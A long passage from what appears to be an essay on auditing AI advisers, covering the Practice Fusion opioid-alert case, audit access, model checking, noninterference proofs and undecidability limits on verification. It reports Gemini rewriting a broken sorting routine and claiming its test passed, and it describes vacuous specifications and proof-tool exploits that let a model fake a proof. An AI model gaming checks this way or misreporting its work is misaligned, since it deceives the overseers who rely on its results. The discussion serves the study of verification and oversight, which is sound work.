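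Even the doctor could not have learned from the code that the sponsor had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million, or that the sponsor's marketing staff had helped design the alert. Nor could he have learned that the two companies had first discussed an alert to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, then dropped it for one that would raise sales. A reviewer sees only the code that was written, so he may have no reason to think of an alert that was dropped.

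The motive was in emails and spreadsheets. According to a U.S. Department of Justice statement of facts, a Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring the sponsor 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. He told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal because they would explain it to the client in person. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of the sponsor's products. Reading the contract as well as the code would therefore have given a reviewer more false reassurance than reading the code alone.

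A lawyer for the sponsor raised doubts in December 2016, when the alert had been running for about five months, and considered pausing it. The employee who had sold the deal then gathered the materials for a legal review, but those materials did not explain the commercial purpose. The alert ran until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. In its charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice attributes tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alerts. The comparison doesn't quite establish that number, because doctors who see more patients in pain would trigger more alerts and also prescribe more opioids. The document also describes a poster on which the two companies reported that opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1%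 to 20.2% of recorded care plans, but left out what doctors had prescribed.

Investigators seem to have reached the alert indirectly. According to the newspaper Seven Days, Vermont prosecutors became interested in medical-records software after one of them noticed that a software error may have contributed to a woman's death. Their first settlement was with another company, eClinicalWorks. They approached Practice Fusion about its government certification in early 2017, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion receives grand jury subpoena related to EHR certification*, and a subpoena in March 2019 also covered kickbacks. In *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*, Ring (2020) reported that the US attorney later said her investigators had discovered the scheme but did not say how. It is therefore unclear whether reading the software played a part.

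The settlement terms suggest where the prosecutors saw the weakness. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History* states that an independent body must review and approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct, and more than 400 are now online. The prosecutors also alleged that it had obtained certification by misrepresenting a data-export feature and had later disabled access to it. The certifiers examined other functions of the software, so even a certificate obtained honestly would have given doctors no information about the pain alert.

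### What should an auditor be able to see?

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding automated decisions accountable. Disclosure is insufficient partly because even experts can misjudge what a program will do from reading its code, especially when its behaviour depends on data or on a machine-learned rule. It also doesn't show whether the operator used the disclosed program for the decision in question. The Practice Fusion case adds another reason, because a reader could have understood the alert perfectly without knowing whose interests it served.

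Kroll and colleagues use cryptography to argue that disclosure is unnecessary. The pension operator could publish a commitment to its ranking rule, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents it cannot change later. For each saver, it could then supply a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the envelope produced her ranking, without revealing the rule. She would know that the operator had fixed the rule in advance and applied the same rule to her as to everyone else, but not that the rule gives 15 points for active management. Kroll and colleagues also want designers to prove chosen properties of the hidden rule, but someone has to choose those properties, and a saver who cannot see the rule would struggle to notice that an important one is missing.

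Sabre supports them in a simpler way. Travel agents and rival airlines detected the bias from the screens, without seeing the code. But they knew the flights well enough to recognise a bad ordering and saw thousands of results, whereas a saver has no expertise and sees only one recommendation.

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send a system questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss. Outside-the-box access covers materials such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that auditors need white-box and outside-the-box access too, because questions alone rarely explain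 why a system behaves as it does and can easily miss rare failures.

This is broadly consistent with Kroll and colleagues, who doubted that disclosing code would be enough but did not claim that asking questions would be. Questioning the pension adviser could show that it keeps recommending B, and reading its code could show whether a ranking bonus or a filter was responsible. If neither was, the training records might show that the developer had rewarded sales of B, and the auditor could then look for the effect in the weights.

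Operators object that this much access could leak trade secrets or the model's weights. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises. These seem a reasonable answer to the risk of leaks, but they don't fix the problem that made the legal review of the pain alert fail, which was that the person with the most to hide chose the documents. An auditor who can demand records and question the people who wrote them is in a much stronger position than one who sees only the documents chosen for them.

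### How much do reviewers miss?

Access to source code helps little if the reviewer misses what is in it. The best measurements of how much reviewers miss come from computer security, where experimenters can count a program's flaws beforehand. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers did not reliably do better, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that did not exist.

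AI reviewers are cheaper to run repeatedly. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested o3, an OpenAI model, on a flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. He gave it about 3,300 lines containing the flaw and ran it 100 times. It found the flaw in eight runs and produced 28 false alarms. When he gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in only one of 100 runs, though it also found a serious flaw he had not known about. The test covered one flaw and one model, and newer models very probably do better. The lower detection rate on the larger input may still matter, because someone hiding a slant can spread it over any number of files.

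Both tests concerned accidental mistakes that any expert would recognize once someone pointed them out. The hidden path from the commission table to partner_level is similar in that it either exists or doesn't. A reviewer who doesn't find one can only cite how carefully he looked as evidence that there is none, whereas a tool that follows every path through the program could rule it out. The 15 points for active management are different because every reviewer could find that line quickly, but they might still disagree about whether to report it.

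## What can be proved about an advisory program?

Mathematical proof has its best chance with an adviser that contains no neural network. Suppose the operator replaces the language model with a few dozen hand-written rules. The new adviser can answer only a handful of questions about the two funds, but it keeps its beliefs in an explicit list, and anyone with the code can look up whether "fund A is cheaper" is on it. Nobody has to infer beliefs from behaviour, so a specification of honesty fits on one line:

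□ (says(p) ⇒ believes(p))

The box means "at every moment of every possible run". The adviser believes p if p is on its list or follows from the list by the adviser's own rules. This is honesty in a narrow sense, because it allows statements that are true but misleading.

### Checking every state

A model checker is a program that tests a specification in every state a system can reach. One of them, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works on agents written in languages such as Gwendolen, in which a programmer sets out an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. As Dennis, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), each Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. When the trigger occurs and the guard holds, the agent can carry out the body. One of the pension adviser's plans might look like this:

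+!advise : { believes cheaper(a) } ← say(cheaper(a))

In words, if the adviser has the goal of giving advice and believes that fund A is cheaper, it says so. (Gwendolen writes B for "believes", which would be confusing here.)

AJPF runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine that records each point where the run could have gone differently. When a run ends, AJPF goes back to the latest point with an untried branch and takes it, repeating this until no branches are left. Most of the branching comes from outside information. The contents of the fact sheets aren't known in advance, so the person doing the check has AJPF supply the agent with every possible combination. In each state, AJPF tests the specification against the agent's beliefs and latest action. The number of different states has to be finite, which also means that the theorems about undecidable properties of arbitrary programs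 don't apply.

A very small adviser can be checked by hand. Suppose it receives two yes-or-no facts: whether some fact sheet shows A as the cheaper fund, and whether some fact sheet shows B as the cheaper fund. Sheets of different ages can disagree, so it may end up believing both. It has three plans and uses the first one that applies:

1. If you believe A is cheaper, say "A is cheaper."
2. If you believe B is cheaper, say "B is cheaper."
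3. Otherwise, say "B is cheaper."

| What it believes | What it says | says(p) ⇒ believes(p) |
|---|---|---|
| A is cheaper | "A is cheaper" | Holds |
| B is cheaper | "B is cheaper" | Holds |
| Both | "A is cheaper" | Holds |
| Neither | "B is cheaper" | Fails |

In the last row, the adviser makes a claim without a belief, and a model checker would report the steps that led there. If the programmer changes the third plan to "say that the fact sheets don't settle it", all four rows pass, and because there are no other rows, the table is a complete proof.

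Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, uses a similar example with four cases, in which a vehicle stops for obstacles and follows paths. She says that the method typically finds errors in situations where several things happen at once. The third row is one such situation, because the adviser says that A is cheaper while also believing that B is cheaper. The specification allows this. If the operator adds "and does not believe the opposite" to the specification, this row fails too, and someone has to write a plan for conflicting fact sheets.

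### What the honest adviser can still get wrong

Suppose the only fact sheet is an old one that gives B's fee as 0.1%. The adviser believes that B is cheaper, says so, and passes. To prove that its answers are true, the operator would have to assume that the fact sheets are correct. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues needed the same kind of assumption for a robot that searches for a buried person. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square of a three-by-three grid. To conclude that it would find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors worked and that the person stayed still. They stress that such guarantees cover a system's decisions, not its effects on the world.

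Now add a third fact, that B pays the operator a commission, and no plan that mentions it. The adviser believes it and never tells the saver. The table doesn't change, because the specification only restricts what the adviser says. The operator could add a second specification:

□ (recommends(B) and believes(commission on B) ⇒ has told the saver about the commission)

The adviser fails this check until someone writes a disclosure plan. So once people agree on a duty to speak, a model checker can test for silence about as easily as for lies. Misleading truths are harder to test for. AJPF's specification language can express intentions, so one could try to prove that the adviser never intends the saver to believe something the adviser itself disbelieves. But AJPF identifies an intention by the name the programmer gave to a goal. An operator who wants savers to overrate B can name the goal "engage_client",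 and the proof will still succeed.

A failed proof is often useful because it shows what narrower claim can be proved. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a simulated robot that was supposed to stop two people from walking into a hole. They proved that the robot always reached its own target. They couldn't prove that nobody fell in, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and the person. But they could prove that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to him, it never believed he had fallen in. Similarly, if we can't prove that an adviser always names the cheaper fund, we may still be able to prove that it does so whenever it has a current fact sheet for each fund.

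The time needed to check every state grows quickly as a program takes more inputs. Dennis reports on a cruise control agent that receives four yes-or-no facts, which gives 16 combinations each time it acts. Proving one property required checking 4,906 states and took just over 32 minutes. Assuming that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once reduced this to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes. An adviser that asks a saver 20 yes-or-no questions could receive more than a million combinations of answers.

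AJPF is also slow for a model checker. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) cites a property that took 9 hours to check in AJPF and 65 seconds in SPIN, an older model checker. SPIN works on a translation of the agent into its own modelling language, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the translation. AJPF instead checks the code the agent will run, as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2022).

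Assumptions that save time can also hide faults. Dennis removed a safeguard from the cruise control so that it was unsafe in general but still passed verification under the assumptions about drivers. A monitor watching the running system then raised a warning when a simulated driver broke those assumptions. A pension operator who assumes that fact sheets never disagree would need a similar monitor.

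### Proving that the commission does not matter

An operator can easily pass the honesty specification by giving the adviser convenient beliefs. Gwendolen lets programmers write rules that derive one belief from others, such as "a fund is better if it pays a commission". The adviser then sincerely believes that B is better and says so. This is a hand-written version of strategic delusion, the worry that training could lead a system to believe what it is rewarded for saying.

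So the saver also needs to know that the commission had no influence on the advice. Let rank(c, k) be the order in which the program lists the funds for client c when the commission table is k. The specification is that, for every client c and any two commission tables k and k′,

rank(c, k) = rank(c, k′)

This is a case of noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computers that hold secrets. A group of users G does not interfere with another user if, for every sequence w of user commands, the other user sees the same output after w as after w with all of G's commands deleted.

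Let G be the operator's sales department, whose only commands edit the commission table, and let the other user be the saver. Let k₀ be the table the system started with. If deleting the sales department's edits never changes what the saver sees, then rank(c, k) = rank(c, k₀), whatever edits produced k. Likewise, rank(c, k′) = rank(c, k₀), so rank(c, k) = rank(c, k′).

One bad conversation is enough to refute the honesty specification, but not noninterference. An adviser that lists B first while B pays a commission might have listed B first without the commission. *Hypercontracts* (2021) therefore classes noninterference among the properties that take two runs to refute. Here the two runs would have the same client and different commission tables, and would end in different rankings.

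The slanted ranking rule from the previous section, which added half of a fund's partner_level to its score, gives an example of such a pair. B comes first by 83 to 78 when its level is 30, but scores only 68 and falls behind A when its level is 0. The rule fails because the order changes. A proof has to cover every pair of tables, because a tester who compared only levels 0 and 10 would have missed this failure. The bonus doesn't change the order until B's level passes 20.

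The usual method is to follow the information through the code. *The Next 700 Relational Program Logics* (2019) describes the basic scheme, in which every storage location gets a label, "high" for private information or "low" for public. For the pension adviser, the commission table is high and the saver's ranking must be low. An information-flow checker goes through the program line by line. It labels partner_level high because the value comes from the table, then score because partner_level is part of the sum, and then the sorted list because the program sorts by score. The checker rejects the program because it shows this list to the saver.

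A program can also leak information through its branches. "If B pays a commission, put B first" copies no number out of the table, but the ranking reveals the commission. The checker therefore also labels as high anything the program sets inside a branch whose condition depends on high data. A program that passes satisfies noninterference for every client and table, and the checker can establish this without running the program. The drawback is that the checker also rejects some programs that satisfy noninterference. For example, "If B pays a commission, sort by fee; otherwise, sort by fee" fails, even though it sorts by fee either way.

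### A proof by doubling the program

A more precise method, self-composition, turns the claim about two runs into a claim about one. The prover copies the program, renames the copy's variables, and combines the two into a single program that runs the original and then the copy on the same client with different commission tables. The specification requires that the combined program always end with two equal rankings. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the technique to a larger class of claims about several runs.

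Suppose the operator has deleted the partner_level term. For each fund f, the two copies compute

score(f) = suitability(c, f) − 10 × fee(f)

score′(f) = suitability(c, f) − 10 × fee(f)

Neither k nor k′ appears on the right-hand side, and both copies have the same client, suitability ratings and fees, so score(f) = score′(f) for every fund f. Both copies then sort the same scores and should produce the same order.

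That last step may fail. Two funds can have equal scores, and many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order. If the program loads the funds from the commission table, and the sales department keeps that table sorted from highest commission to lowest, tied funds will come out in order of commission. The proof could not be completed until the programmer broke ties some other way, such as by fund name. A human reviewer could easily miss this problem, since commissions don't appear anywhere in the ranking rule.

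Self-composition doesn't wrongly reject programs, but it is hard to automate. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes earlier researchers who tried it and found that existing automatic tools could not handle many realistic programs. This limitation hardly matters for a ten-line ranking rule.

If two rivals have to share one rule-based adviser, this is probably the best evidence they could get. The statement is short enough for both to read, and each can run the checker on its own computer. They still have to agree that it is the right statement, and they might not.

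The operator who gives 15 points to any fund with "active management" passes, because both copies of the program add the points whatever the commission table contains. The advice may therefore be slanted even though the theorem is true. The theorem also doesn't cover payments that never appear in the table, such as the "marketing contribution".

Proving noninterference for everything the saver sees would also rule out disclosing the commission, because an adviser that tells savers about the commission must give different replies when it changes. A sensible operator would prove noninterference for the ranking alone and let a separate line of the reply depend on the table.

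### What changes when a trained model does the ranking

Suppose a trained model now ranks the funds, and the surrounding program never passes it the commission table. If M(c) is the model's ranking for client c, then rank(c, k) = M(c) = rank(c, k′), and the proof is shorter than before. However, if the trainers rewarded sales of B, M may put B first for every client, and it would keep doing so even if B stopped paying commission. The proof is sound, but it shows only that the model doesn't read the table when it answers.

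This follows from how the definition works. Goguen and Meseguer take a machine with a fixed starting state and ask what difference later commands make. The weights are part of that machine, and training finished before the first command arrived. To bring training in, one would have to compare the model with the model that the same company would have trained under a different commission table:

M trained under k (c) = M trained under k′ (c)

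Information-flow checking could help with part of this by showing, for example, that a file recording which savers bought B never reaches the training program. But it can't rule out that an employee who knows what commission B pays will be influenced by it when deciding which conversations to reward.

A more basic problem with the honesty specification is that a trained model has no list of beliefs for the checker to look up. Even an adviser that follows explicit rules falls outside the proof if it can learn new ones. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that revise their beliefs and objectives, and that such agents should also check themselves while they run.

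One compromise is to use rules for the important decisions. Luckcuck and colleagues propose this for robots in nuclear plants, with a rule-based agent making the high-level choices and neural networks doing narrower jobs such as classifying images. A pension adviser could similarly rank the funds with verified code and use a language model only to explain the ranking. This would be an improvement, because the saver could ignore the explanation and read the list. But the proof about the ranking wouldn't cover the explanation, which could describe fund A as cheaper "though many long-term savers prefer B". Checking the explanation would require another method, such as testing the model's replies.

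Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, used language models to produce a machine-checked proof about an AI agent's framework, the software through which its model acts. They state that the proof does not cover truthfulness or non-deception.

### The cost of verified software, and its bugs

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and that a 200,000-line proof covers 7,500 of them. The group puts the total effort for design, documentation, implementation and verification at about 25 person-years.

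That is roughly 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code, and one person-year for every 300 lines. At this rate, a 300-line ranking routine would take a person-year, which a pension company could afford. It would probably take much less, because the 25 person-years include new research and new tools, and because the seL4 team proved that the code does everything its specification requires, which is a much stronger claim than that a routine doesn't depend on one table. The full program around a modern adviser, with its database, web server and libraries, would be much harder to verify because it can easily run to millions of lines.

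The money spent on proofs can give stronger grounds for trusting software. The seL4 team quotes researchers who spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find wrong-code errors. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports a proof of the seL4 kernel that reaches down to binary machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

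Verified systems can still have bugs in the parts their proofs rely on. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that each run across several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. More than eight months of searching found none in the verified protocols. The bugs were in the specifications, in the tools used alongside the proofs, and in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified part to everything else.

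The pension adviser has all of these. Its specification may ignore the charge for leaving fund B. Its shim includes the routine that converts the fund company's fee file into numbers, and a misplaced decimal point would give the verified ranking rule the wrong fee. The tool that runs the checker might report success when the check never finished. Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor of a verified adviser should spend most of their time checking these places and very little on the theorem.

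Programmers may also verify a design and then write code that doesn't match it. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* argues that this happens with Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines. The formal specification covers only the core of the protocol, and programmers who build from it add their own mistakes. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point agrees with the 2017 study.

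### When an AI writes the proof

Language models can now write many of the proofs that once took specialists months. The proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so in principle nobody needs to trust the model. If using models makes proofs cheap, operators may verify much more of the code around an adviser than anyone would have paid for before.

But it makes the choice of statement more important. Proof engineers once gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately broken sorting routine and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the routine correctly, tested its own version and reported that it passed. A model that has to prove something about a messy ranking program may similarly write a tidier program and prove the theorem about that.

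The proof tools have weak points too, since their designers mostly expected users who wanted correct proofs. The proof tool ACL2 lets a user mark a section as trusted, and engineers have used this to make it accept that 1 + 1 = 3. The developers of Agda, another proof tool, label reports that show a way to prove a falsehood, and one count found 74 closed reports and 9 open ones. Anyone who reads a proof can notice a section marked as trusted, but few people will read 200,000 lines that a machine wrote overnight. A separate checker for Lean, a widely used proof tool, is meant to withstand authors who are trying to cheat, and both sides in a dispute over a shared adviser would want a similar checker.

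None of this helps if the specification is empty. Suppose a programmer, or a model told to make the proof succeed, renames the adviser's speaking action from "say" to "reply". Then says(p) is never true, and □ (says(p) ⇒ believes(p)) holds in every state of every run, however much the adviser lies. The proof is valid, so a proof checker will accept it. An auditor can catch this by deliberately restoring the plan that says "B is cheaper" when the adviser doesn't know, then running the check again. If the check still succeeds, the specification wasn't testing what the adviser tells savers.

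## Do undecidability theorems rule out a proof of honesty?

Theorems dating back to the 1930s show that nobody can build a checker that correctly classifies every possible adviser as honest or dishonest from its code. A regulator with hundreds of advisers to approve might want such a checker, since each proof in the previous section covered only one program. It doesn't follow that nobody can prove any AI system safe or honest, a much stronger claim for which people sometimes cite the same theorems.

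### An adviser that lies if another program stops

The halting problem is to find out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every program. If some algorithm H did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the code of any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. When D is given its own code, H is wrong about D either way, because D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever.

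Now suppose a company sells a general honesty checker. Take any program M and build a pension adviser around it. The adviser has a single belief, that fund A is cheaper, and answers every question in three steps:

1. Count the characters in the question, and call the number n.
2. Run M for n steps.
3. If M has stopped by then, say "B is cheaper." Otherwise, say "A is cheaper."

This adviser is honest on every possible question exactly when M never stops. If M stops after 5,000 steps, for example, the adviser lies to anyone whose question has at least 5,000 characters. A checker that classified all such advisers correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. The adviser always gives an answer, so the difficulty doesn't come from programs that hang.

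H. G. Rice published a general version in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never recommends B to anyone under 30" is such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 300 lines, which can be checked by counting.

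Honesty in the sense of says(p) ⇒ believes(p) doesn't quite fit Rice's theorem either, because two programs that always give the same replies could keep different lists of beliefs. The construction above avoids this problem by fixing the adviser's belief and varying only what it says. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) similarly warn in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that the word "deception" alone isn't enough for Rice's theorem to apply, and that anyone who invokes the theorem must first specify the property and the class of programs.

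Dishonesty is easier to establish than honesty. If the adviser's beliefs are on a list, a tester who tries every possible question in order of length will eventually find a lie if there is one, but no such search can confirm that there are none. So in any proof system that never proves a falsehood, some honest advisers can't be proven honest. If they all could, a program could search for a proof and a lie at the same time and would always find one or the other. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. But a saver needs only one adviser that has a proof.

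### Building from verified parts

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems in general. It assumes a judge function that returns whether an output is acceptable for a given input. No algorithm can determine, for every model, whether its outputs will always pass this judge. The paper's example is a model that contains a copy of its own verifier. In the pension case, the adviser would run the honesty checker on its own code. If the result was "honest", it would tell savers that B is cheaper, and if the result was "dishonest", it would tell them that A is cheaper.

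Melo and colleagues still see a way to prove things about AI systems. They suggest starting from a finite set of components that engineers have already proved to have some property, and a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve it. By induction, every system built this way has the property too. There are infinitely many such systems, so the restriction may leave plenty to choose from. Their example is running time. One layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a stack of finitely many layers does too, and the network always finishes.

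Honesty is harder to carry over from the parts to the whole. Building an honest adviser from honest parts would first require ways of connecting them that rule out the case from section 2, in which one component sincerely passes on another's commission-based ranking.

In the same paper, Melo and colleagues also propose running the judge on every output and replacing any that fails with a harmless one, such as "I can't answer that." As long as the model always finishes, the combined system then passes by construction, whatever the model outputs. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the hard part.

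### When the property is truth

Evans and colleagues wanted standards for AI to require truthfulness rather than honesty. Whoever judged an AI by such a standard would have to recognise falsehoods, and for some subjects no algorithm can recognise them all.

Arithmetic is the standard example. Its sentences are about whole numbers and use only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical words such as "not", "every" and "some". Any finished run of a program can be encoded as one very large number, and "x encodes a finished run of M" can be expressed in this language. So for every program M, the arithmetic sentence "No number encodes a finished run of M" is true exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could determine, for every arithmetic sentence, whether it is true would therefore solve the halting problem. No machine can even list all the true sentences and no false ones. If one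 could, we could settle any sentence by waiting for it or its negation to appear on the list. The impossibility of such a list also follows from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931.

A pension adviser rarely deals with sentences like these. Comparing two balances after 20 years means multiplying known numbers, which a pocket calculator can do. Even claims about every whole number are decidable if they involve addition but not multiplication. Nobody knows today whether A will be ahead in 20 years because markets are unpredictable, not because the question is undecidable.

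Amer and colleagues work out what undecidability means for guardrails, the filters that check a model's output before anyone uses it. A policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a filter is exact if it blocks every text in the set and passes all others. Their Theorem 1 is that, for a model that could produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can tell for every text whether the policy forbids it.

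If there is an algorithm that decides the policy, the filter can run it. Conversely, suppose an exact filter exists and someone wants to know whether the policy forbids a text w. She can go through all combinations of prompts and random seeds until one makes the model produce w. The search always ends, because the model can produce any text. She then gives w to the filter, and its verdict is her answer. So the model and the filter together are an algorithm that decides the policy.

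If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected filter would decide the policy. A filter that blocks every forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

The paper is version 0.1 of a preprint, dated 5 November 2026, and Amer and colleagues used AI tools to prepare it. Its reliability matters little, because the proof is short enough to check by hand and they present their results as consequences of what Turing, Gödel and Rice proved. The paper is mainly useful for showing which promises cannot be kept. "The adviser never states a false sentence of arithmetic, and we never block a true one" is impossible to guarantee for a model that can output any sentence. "Every fee the adviser states matches the current fact sheet" is decidable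 once the format for stating fees is fixed.

Exact enforcement is also possible for some actions. If the pension adviser can place orders, a monitor could block any purchase of B until the program has displayed a notice about the commission. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be exact if someone has specified the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. The monitor doesn't need to predict anything from the adviser's code. But if the harm lies in what the adviser tells the saver, the monitor has to judge the text before she reads it, and the original problem returns.

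Whether a true statement is misleading also depends on its effect on the hearer. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recognise every message that leads to a harmful action by a hearer that runs any program it receives, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. They point out that this is not a theorem about persuasion, so it doesn't show that the effect of a sales pitch on an ordinary saver is undecidable.

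### How often would a filter fail?

A filter that makes mistakes on infinitely many texts may still make too few in practice to notice. Suppose a finite set of texts covers 99.9% of what a model produces in practice. A filter could pass the permitted texts in this set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block fewer than one output in a thousand. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy, even an undecidable one. But building it requires finding out which texts in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every set. Theorems that do set a minimum rate of false statements rely on statistical assumptions about training.

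A low average error rate gives little assurance if somebody chooses the outputs to get past the filter. Suppose an adversary controls a share α of conversations, gets a forbidden answer through with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time it succeeds. The average loss per conversation is then at least α × σ × λ. In the pension case, the adversary could be the operator. If it tries to slant its advice in one conversation in a hundred, succeeds half the time, and costs the saver 44,000 when it does, the average loss is at least 220 per conversation, however well the filter handles ordinary questions. The same calculation applies to decidable policies whenever the filter is imperfect.

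### Two broader claims from 2026

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify all the behaviour that complies with a policy. Let x be a record of one input, one output and the policy, and let P(x) mean that x shows compliance. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. Hasan proves that a sound formal theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is large enough.

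The proof adapts a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the theory proved such a statement. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the x in it. This program needs little more than the theory's rules and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. For large n, the program would be shorter than n bits, so K(x) could not be greater than n, and the theory would have proved a false statement.

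This is sound, but it doesn't follow, as Hasan infers, that some complex records that comply can't be certified as compliant. The theory can't prove that such a record is complex, but that doesn't stop it from proving that the record complies. Suppose P(x) means that the fee in the adviser's answer equals the fee on the fact sheet. A verifier can compare the two numbers in every record, however long and irregular the rest of the conversation is, and certify every record that passes. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead, but if the theory couldn't prove P(x), there would be no proof in that theory to attach.

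Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes stronger assumptions, namely that an AI system can rewrite itself and compute anything that a computer with unlimited memory can. Rice's theorem rules out a single verifier for all such systems. He also considers limiting verification to finite machines, as Melo and colleagues suggest, but objects that this works only for one machine at a time. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, implies that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, so a safety guarantee for all possible finite machines is impossible too. He accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, though the search may take impossibly long.

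His result about self-modification is another case of Rice's theorem. If a way of rewriting systems makes some safe systems unsafe, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether the next rewrite will change a given system's safety status. That would be a serious problem for an adviser that changed its own code during the working day, but it matters less for one whose operator replaces the weights every few months. The operator can keep the old version running until someone proves the new one safe. This policy is consistent with the theorem, though it might mean rejecting some good updates because nobody can prove them safe.

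Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor good enough for the job would need a supervisor of its own. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out for itself whether the first system is safe. But a proof checker only has to confirm that each step of a supplied proof follows the rules, and it can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself.

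### Counting the inputs

A deployed language model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, and its operator can cap the length of its replies. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and one could in principle try them all. Honesty is decidable for such a model, provided someone has settled what the model believes.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an adviser has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts questions of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the number of possible questions is

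100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each had tested a billion billion questions a second for a billion billion seconds, which is longer than the universe has existed, together they would have tested 10^80 × 10^18 × 10^18 = 10^116 questions, or one in every 10^4,884 possible questions.

Melo and colleagues make the same point about their own example, a network that takes L bits of input and so has 2^L possible inputs. They want designers to keep the number of possible states near 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. The pension adviser has about 2^16,610 possible questions.

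A short proof can cover a very large number of cases. The induction in section 1 covered infinitely many years in a few lines, and a noninterference proof covers every possible commission table. Both work because the program treats all the cases the same way, for a reason that someone can state briefly. Programmers can write code to have this kind of structure, but training isn't designed to produce it, and current tools for verifying neural networks depend on finding enough of it in the weights. For a trained adviser, it is more useful to ask whether a short enough argument exists than whether honesty is decidable.

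### Can engineers design systems so that proofs exist?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* that powerful AI should come with mathematical proofs of safety. Omohundro answers those who cite the halting problem by saying that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. This is a correct reply to the objection from Turing's and Rice's theorems, but the more serious criticism of the programme has little to do with undecidability.

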